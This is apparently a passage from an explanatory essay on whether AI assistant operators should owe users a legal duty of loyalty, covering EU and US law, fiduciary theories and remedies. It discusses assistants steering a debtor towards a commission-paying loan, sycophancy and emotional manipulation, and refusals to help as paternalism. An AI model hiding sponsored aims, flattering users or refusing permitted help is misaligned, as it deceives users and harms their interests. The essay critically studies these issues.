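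On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the same Act as a very large online search engine, a different legal category. By January 2027, OpenAI must therefore begin to assess and reduce the serious risks its service poses, submit to independent audits and publish a searchable record of its adverts. The designation does not extend the ban on sensitive profiling to ChatGPT, because that ban is one of the rules for platforms.

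It's also unclear how far the new duties apply to conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on the search function's 159.1 million users, while much of what people do in ChatGPT involves no search. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission agrees, independent researchers could seek data on how OpenAI handles people's well-being.

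Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of harmful influence. The first is the use of purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The second is the exploitation of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

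Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, kept that date but gave providers of systems already on the market a few more months to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Neither duty requires an operator to reveal who is paying for a recommendation.

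### A sponsored loan for a man in debt

Suppose the man whose working hours have been cut tells an assistant that he owes money on several credit cards and has felt low for weeks. The assistant recommends a consolidation loan without mentioning that the lender pays the operator a commission.

In the United States, HIPAA does not apply because the operator isn't working for the user's doctor or insurer. The Investment Advisers Act does not apply because an ordinary loan is not a security, and Illinois's law does not apply because recommending a loan isn't therapy. The companion laws might require the operator to tell the user that he is talking to an AI, and to offer help if he mentioned suicide, but they have little to do with the loan.

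The clearest violation is deception. The FTC has long treated undisclosed payment for an endorsement as deceptive if it would affect how people judge the recommendation, and a commission on a loan surely would. Steering users towards a loan to earn commission could also be deceptive under the FTC's July proposal, which extends this idea to an AI system's hidden aims. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a company may deceive users if it steers replies towards undisclosed "ideological or other objectives" that conflict with what users reasonably expect.

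Lawyers disagree about this wider theory. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what accuracy means for them. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the First Amendment limits what the agency can do. These objections are stronger for political answers, where people dispute what counts as neutral, than for paid recommendations. US courts give little protection to misleading commercial speech, and the case against a hidden commission doesn't depend on the wider theory. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* notes that the proposal is not a rule and creates no new obligations.

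The operator could probably avoid a deception charge by disclosing the commission prominently. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the disclosure would have to make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of the ones the user expects. A small "Sponsored" label might not meet that standard. Even a disclosure that satisfies the law might do little to protect the borrower, since labels and a warning had little effect in the Princeton book experiments.

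That result could support a claim of unfairness, which disclosure doesn't automatically defeat. The man's lawyer could argue that he couldn't reasonably avoid the harm because the assistant played down free debt advice. The operator would answer that he could have compared loans elsewhere before signing.

Federal consumer finance law offers another argument because it bans "abusive" practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in their interests. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces this law, warned that comparison websites could break it by steering people towards products that earned the sites more. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute has not changed. The operator could still dispute whether it is offering a financial service, and whether anyone reasonably relies on a chatbot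 to act in their interests.

In Washington, the operator would need his consent to choose a loan using information about his mental health, such as his low mood, but not if it relied on the debt alone. He would have trouble proving which information it used without the company's records. In Utah, the outcome would depend on whether a reasonable person would expect this assistant to help manage a mental health condition. If so, the operator could not use his messages to choose the product, even with a label.

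In the European Union, using his low mood to select the loan would normally require explicit consent. The GDPR's definition of health data includes mental health, and the Court of Justice has read the special categories broadly, though the operator might argue that feeling low for a few weeks does not qualify. On a strict reading, the operator needs a legal ground such as explicit consent even to process the remark in order to answer him. The Digital Services Act's ban on sensitive profiling would not apply to an assistant that is not an online platform.

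The AI Act is harder to apply. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, being over-indebted can count as a vulnerable economic situation. The guidelines treat loneliness differently because anyone can experience it, and ordinary low mood is probably similar. Hiding a commission and telling the model to play down free alternatives could also amount to a deceptive technique. But the loan would have to be likely to cause him significant harm. An expensive loan he can't repay might meet that test, while one that cuts his interest costs would not.

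Ordinary EU consumer law is a simpler route. It treats hiding the commercial purpose of a recommendation as misleading if this is likely to affect the consumer's decision. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, comes closer to a duty of loyalty by requiring lenders and credit intermediaries to act in the consumer's best interests when they give personal recommendations on loans. The operator could argue that it only introduces borrowers to a lender, which does not make it an intermediary under the directive. That argument is weaker if the assistant has discussed the man's finances and told him which loan to take.

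Most of these claims would weaken if the operator gave an independent answer and showed the loan below it as a clearly labelled advert. The data rules and the company's own promises would still apply. OpenAI's policy excludes adverts from conversations about serious financial hardship, which goes further than US law requires. But if OpenAI regularly showed loan adverts in such conversations, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception.

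## Whether the company should owe its users loyalty

In the United States, the man steered towards a consolidation loan could accuse the operator of deception but probably not of disloyalty, because the law imposes no general duty of loyalty on companies that run assistants. Some legal scholars and philosophers think it should. By loyalty they mean that an adviser puts the client's interests ahead of the adviser's own when the two conflict, which doesn't require any affection for the client.

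### The argument in steps

The case for such a duty runs roughly as follows:

1. The user depends on the assistant for advice about something important.
2. To get useful advice, the user reveals weaknesses, such as debts or fears.
3. The user can't tell whether the advice serves them or the operator.
4. The operator knows this and can profit from it.
5. The operator should therefore have a duty to put the user's interests first.

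The evidence is strongest for the second step, since people tell assistants about illness, debt and failing marriages. The third step holds for much personal guidance. Someone can look up a drug dose, but few participants in the Princeton book experiments noticed they were being steered. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that users also can't check whether a company has adjusted its model to favour a product.

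The first step applies more strongly to some users than to others. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer depends on the assistant far more than someone who wants a second opinion on a pension. The fourth step is clearest when the operator earns a commission.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A driver who needs her car for work tomorrow depends on the mechanic, tells him so, can't judge whether the brakes need replacing, and knows he will profit from replacing them. The law forbids him to lie to her, but it doesn't generally require him to put her interests first.

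Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a fiduciary relationship arises when one party undertakes, openly or by implication, to act for another, who reasonably relies on that undertaking. Operators give this undertaking by designing assistants that seem attentive, constant and concerned for the user. In his view, this applies to a general assistant once someone has used it for months, customised it and trusted it with personal details. Fiduciary law can enforce such an undertaking even if the contract disclaims it.

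The case for a duty of loyalty is weakest on whether users rely on the company to be loyal. Only a minority of users in the Elon survey thought that AI cares about their well-being, but most people in the AI Security Institute's trial said they had followed the AI's advice. People seem to rely on the advice more than they trust its source. That supports a duty covering the advice, even toward users who are wary of the company.

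### Trust, vulnerability and manipulation

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walk to set their clocks, but he would not have betrayed them by oversleeping. Trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, and so risking harm if they lack it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, argue that AI systems have no motivation to help users for the users' own sake, and that the companies behind them may see users in transactional terms. If so, the law can still make a company act as a person of goodwill would, even though it can't create the goodwill itself.

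Baier also proposed that a relationship of trust is morally bad to the extent that one party relies on something about the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. A secret commission fails this test because the operator relies on the borrower not knowing about it, but a labelled advert below an honest answer can pass.

Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that our special responsibilities come from other people's vulnerability to our choices, not from our promises. On this view, a company could have special responsibilities to its users without having promised them anything. But the principle would also protect a driver who relies on a garage, and a husband whose wife complains about him to an assistant. It is a good reason to protect users from harm, but a weaker one for putting them ahead of everyone else.

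Theories of manipulation help explain what a disloyal assistant does wrong. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. This definition fits the unlabelled book promotions, but not the companion chatbots that openly made users feel guilty for leaving. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) covers both, because it defines manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator considers appropriate. An assistant built to make a debtor more frightened than the facts warrant would therefore be a tool of manipulation even if it admitted that it was selling a loan.

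Sycophancy is harder to call manipulation because it can occur without anyone at the company intending it. A duty of loyalty can still apply. Lange treats users' satisfaction ratings as an imperfect measure of their interests, so relying on them is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal when the company knows the measure is misleading and leaves it uncorrected because correcting it would reduce engagement.

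### Balkin's information fiduciaries

The best-known proposal, which predates today's assistants, is in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating some online companies as information fiduciaries, which could not use people's information against them even if they had never promised not to. He started from the duties of lawyers, doctors and accountants, who may not use what clients tell them against those clients. Online companies may generally use personal information as they like unless their own terms forbid it, and they can change those terms.

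He did not want to hold Google to the same rules as a psychotherapist. A company's duties would depend on the service it offers, the trust that service invites and the dependence it creates, not on the company's size. He also thought the approach would survive a First Amendment challenge, because a lawyer generally has no free-speech right to reveal a client's secrets, though a stranger who learned them might.

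Balkin's 2020 restatement, *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, adds that the duties should "run with the data", so that anyone who later receives the data has the same obligations. If that had been the law this autumn, the buyer of Character.AI would have had to accept the duties along with the chats. Companies would keep their legal immunity for what users post if they accepted fiduciary duties, let other services connect to theirs and opened their algorithms to inspection. That bargain suits social networks better than assistants, because an assistant's operator generates the replies itself and so has a weaker claim to immunity.

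Balkin's model needs legislation to have much effect. According to the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary under the common law, and the idea is more useful as a framework for new statutes.

### Khan and Pozen's criticism

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School attacked the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that Facebook's directors, for example, already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users, and that the company has little reason to put users first as long as only advertisers pay it. They also feared that a fiduciary law would take the place of reforms aimed at market power. Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, notes that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had sounded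 supportive, which may mean he did not expect the duty to cost the company much.

Two of Khan and Pozen's other criticisms are much weaker when applied to assistants. They pointed out that Facebook provides access to a network, not individual judgement like a doctor's, and that it doesn't need people's secrets to do so. An assistant does give individual advice, and it can't advise someone on whether they can afford to leave a job, for example, without knowing about their mortgage. ChatGPT also has paying subscribers, so advertisers are not its only customers.

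*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2020) gives the fullest answer to Khan and Pozen's objection that a duty to users would conflict with directors' duty to shareholders. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. A director who knowingly makes the company break a duty to its users can be personally liable, even if the breach is profitable. On this reading, a duty to users limits what directors may do for shareholders, much as a minimum wage law does. Tuch adds that the financial industry has worked under comparable duties without running into that conflict.

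OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so users can't rely on it.

The criticism about the business model has more force. Balkin argued in a 2020 essay that the duty is consistent with directors' obligations, would transform existing business models and is no substitute for competition law. Khan and Pozen had written that he ruled out dismantling advertising based on people's behaviour, so either he changed his position or he expects a transformation that stops short of dismantling it. Tuch replies that temptation is a reason to impose fiduciary duties rather than an objection to them. That is true, but a company will tend to read its duty narrowly if it earns more by doing so, and outsiders can't correct it without seeing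 how it trains the model.

### A duty to avoid conflicts

*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2022) tries to specify more precisely what loyalty forbids. The duty would arise when a company invites people's trust, they trust it and make themselves vulnerable by exposing information, and it controls their data and what they see online. The company would then be forbidden to design its product or process data in ways that conflict with their best interests. Users could not waive the duty by clicking "I agree". Some practices would count as disloyal unless the company could justify them, which matters for the man in debt because he can't see the operator's records.

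They limit the duty to what people have exposed. A dating app must look after its users' interests in dating, but needn't remind them to brush their teeth. This barely limits the duty for a general assistant, because the same person may tell it about her dental health, her dates and her car payments in one week. The limit would work better if it applied to each conversation separately, so that the operator would not have to look after her interests in her marriage when she asked for a soup recipe.

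*The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) proposes adding specific rules to a general duty of loyalty in five areas, including personalisation and influence. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) recommends the same combination for AI, partly because clear prohibitions can cover problems that are hard to solve through machine learning. For example, "don't take a commission on a loan" is easier to turn into a training target than "do what is best for the user".

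### Proposals written for assistants

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report, that an assistant should respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society. They do not ask for undivided loyalty to users, but they say that relationships with an assistant should benefit users, preserve their autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. This standard gives weight to people outside the conversation, but "appropriately" doesn't settle whether users' interests should prevail over a developer's need for revenue. In *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025), some of the same researchers go a little further and ask developers to acknowledge a duty of care to users who invest emotionally or financially in AI companions.

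Lange's account is stricter. Operators have four duties: loyalty, care, good faith (using power over the product only for purposes that users have authorised) and candour about important facts. An operator must remove a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must stop the conflict from affecting its judgement, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who train the model, and by letting independent reviewers inspect the training. If that fails too, it must give up the activity. Lange thinks stopping a conflict from affecting judgement is harder for AI companies than for financial advisers, because a commission is separate from the advice, while a company can train the model partly to increase engagement.

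The duty of care he proposes also creates a problem for privacy. Some harms, such as a slow drift into delusion, show up only over months, so he argues that operators must monitor for them, and that an operator that could detect them but doesn't has already failed in its duty. He accepts that this gives operators more power to observe people. He would still let an operator choose a design that keeps it from reading chats, provided it does so to protect privacy and not to avoid learning of harm.

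### When the user wants something unwise

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to help him write a resignation letter because he plans to live by trading cryptocurrency with his savings. Richards and Hartzog describe two models of loyalty that could guide its response. Lawyers mostly follow an informed client's wishes, even unwise ones, while a teenage orphan's trustee may refuse to buy the teenager a sports car. Richards and Hartzog prefer the trustee's model for technology companies because ordinary users rarely understand what happens to their data.

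That reason doesn't apply to the resignation, because the man knows his own job and what he wants from life, even if he knows nothing about model training. A loyal operator should therefore choose protective settings for his data without being asked, but defer to him about his career. The assistant should tell him plainly how long his savings would last if he lost money each month, then help with the letter. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) takes a similar view of vaping, saying the assistant should warn users about it but still give them information. It suggests that refusals should depend on how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and whether it falls on others.

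Lange also argues that a company can break its duty of good faith without a selfish motive. He imagines a company that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is good for them. It announces the change and expects to lose engagement. He thinks it still breaks the duty if it imposes the change on people who had set the assistant up differently, because they never authorised the company to improve them. This is persuasive for changes of style but less so for flattery, since someone who asks whether a business plan is sound expects an honest answer. Flattering replies also breach the duty of candour that Lange himself proposes, so he has good grounds for letting an operator correct them.

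### When the other person is absent

When a user describes a quarrel with a partner, loyalty to the user is often a reason to ask what the partner would say. A person deciding whether to end a marriage needs an accurate picture of it, so the user's interest and the partner's often coincide. If the assistant simply took the user's side, nobody in the chat would speak for the partner. A lawyer also takes one side, but the other spouse can hire a lawyer too, and a judge hears both.

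Suppose a husband asks an assistant to help him hide savings before a divorce. Succeeding would benefit him, but loyalty doesn't allow a lawyer to help a client commit fraud, and it shouldn't allow an assistant to either. The assistant can still explain honestly what the law lets him keep.

Loyalty is also difficult when a husband and wife may both be confiding in the same assistant. A law firm would normally refuse to act for both spouses, but a company with a billion users can't avoid serving people in conflict with each other. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. At a minimum, the company should never let what one spouse has disclosed affect the advice it gives the other. That rule would stop the company from warning a wife about a danger it had learned of only from her husband, so the rule would need an exception for serious threats, as therapists' confidentiality has.

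### When the sponsored product is the best one

Lange would call it a breach if the operator earned a commission on the consolidation loan, even if the loan were the cheapest way for the man to pay off his cards and he seemed to lose nothing. Lange compares this to a trustee investing a beneficiary's money in a venture from which the trustee personally profits, which is wrong even if the investment succeeds.

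A commission can make an assistant's advice less reliable even for the people it suits. Suppose the loan is the best choice for 40 of every 100 borrowers, and the assistant recommends it to all 40, but also to another 20 because of the commission. All 60 get the same confident reply, and each has a one in three chance of being among the 20. The borrowers who got good advice can't tell that they did.

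Erickson would let the operator disclose the conflict, remove it or decline to advise. Disclosure is the least demanding option, but sponsorship labels had little effect in the Princeton experiments. The operator could remove the conflict and still recommend a good loan by refusing the commission or passing it on to the borrower.

### The objections from access, paternalism and innovation

The most serious objection is that a strict duty could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Someone who can't afford a subscription or a professional may be better off with an assistant that has a slight conflict of interest than with none. Britain banned commission on new retail investment advice at the end of 2012, and a 2016 review for the government found that advice was often too expensive for people with small sums. Liability could also hurt users, because if every mistake about a rash or a lease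 could lead to a lawsuit, operators would tell people to see a doctor or a lawyer instead of answering.

The comparison with Britain has limits, because a human adviser must be paid for every hour, while one more conversation costs an operator little. The point about liability is a good reason to separate loyalty from care. A law could punish an operator for taking money to recommend a lease without making the operator liable for every honest mistake about leases. It could also allow adverts that don't affect the assistant's answers. Richards and Hartzog would accept targeted adverts that are transparent and serve the user, and would let other targeted adverts disappear.

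One objection is that a duty to serve users' "best interests" is paternalistic, because it invites a company to decide what is good for a billion adults. The company would judge their drinking, religion and marriages from a detailed record of their private lives, and could present any refusal to help as concern. Richards and Hartzog concede that every duty of loyalty is somewhat paternalistic. The danger is much smaller if the duty mainly forbids conflicts of interest, because a regulator can forbid a company to sell a lonely user's attention without deciding what is good for that user.

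Critics can also argue that a vague duty would slow useful innovation. A large company can afford separate teams, outside reviewers and lawyers to interpret "loyalty", but a start-up with ten employees can't, so the law might protect the large companies it was supposed to restrain. Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices manage with such duties and that the industry has plenty of money, but this doesn't address the start-up's problem. Richards and Hartzog answer better that negligence was also vague until courts gradually made it clearer. Richards and Hartzog would also put the heaviest obligations on the companies with the most power over people. A start-up could skip the outside reviewers and still obey a ban on secret commissions, which costs nothing to administer.

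### Other ways to protect users

Hitzig, the economist who left OpenAI over its adverts, argues that companies don't have to choose between exploiting free users and excluding them. The table compares the three remedies proposed in Hitzig's essay with the other main options.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on adverts in sensitive conversations | The operator can't sell access to someone at a vulnerable moment | Cases the classifier misses, and flattery |
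| Cross-subsidy | Business customers pay for free users | The wish to keep people using the product |
| Independent oversight | Outsiders can block changes to the rules on data | Influence that the overseers can't detect |
| Data trust or cooperative | Users' representatives control how others reuse chats | The operator's control over the answers |
| Disclosure and competition | Users can leave a company they distrust | Steering that users don't notice |
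| Duty of loyalty | The operator has to avoid or justify conflicts of any kind | Uncertainty about what counts, and problems of proof |

A ban on adverts in sensitive contexts is the easiest of these to enforce. OpenAI already has such a rule, and a law would stop the company from narrowing it.

Hitzig suggests a cross-subsidy funded by a surcharge on businesses that use AI to replace skilled labour, modelled on the fund through which US telecom companies keep rural and low-income phone service affordable. At the August rate, the surcharge would have to raise only about $1 billion a year to replace OpenAI's advertising revenue, though the company expects that revenue to grow. The surcharge would probably have to be compulsory for every operator, because if only one charged it, its business customers could move to a rival.

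She wants oversight by a board of experts and users' representatives, with binding power over which conversations may inform adverts, what counts as a material change of policy and what the company tells users. Such a board could have ruled on OpenAI's narrower health exclusion before it took effect. She points to German companies, where workers can hold up to half the seats on supervisory boards. But users are harder to organise than workers. When Facebook let its users vote on new policies in 2012, fewer than 700,000 of about a billion took part, far short of the 30% needed to bind the company. Appointed representatives would probably work better than mass votes.

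Her model for a data trust is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members keep encrypted health data and decide case by case whether researchers may use it. A trust couldn't keep chats from an assistant's operator in the same way, but it could control whether they are later sold or used for training or advertising. If a trust had held Character.AI's chats, the bankruptcy court would have had much less to sell.

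Relying on disclosure and competition would interfere least with companies. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) expect loyal assistants to have a marketing advantage, since people share more with an assistant they trust. Anthropic's promise to carry no adverts shows that companies compete on the parts of loyalty that customers can see. But an undisclosed commission or a reward for flattery is invisible to customers, so a company that gives these up earns less without looking any better. Leaving is also hard for someone whose assistant has months of context about her illness and her marriage. Lange would have operators let users take that history with them where possible. This would make it easier to leave, but it would also give a second company a copy of her secrets.
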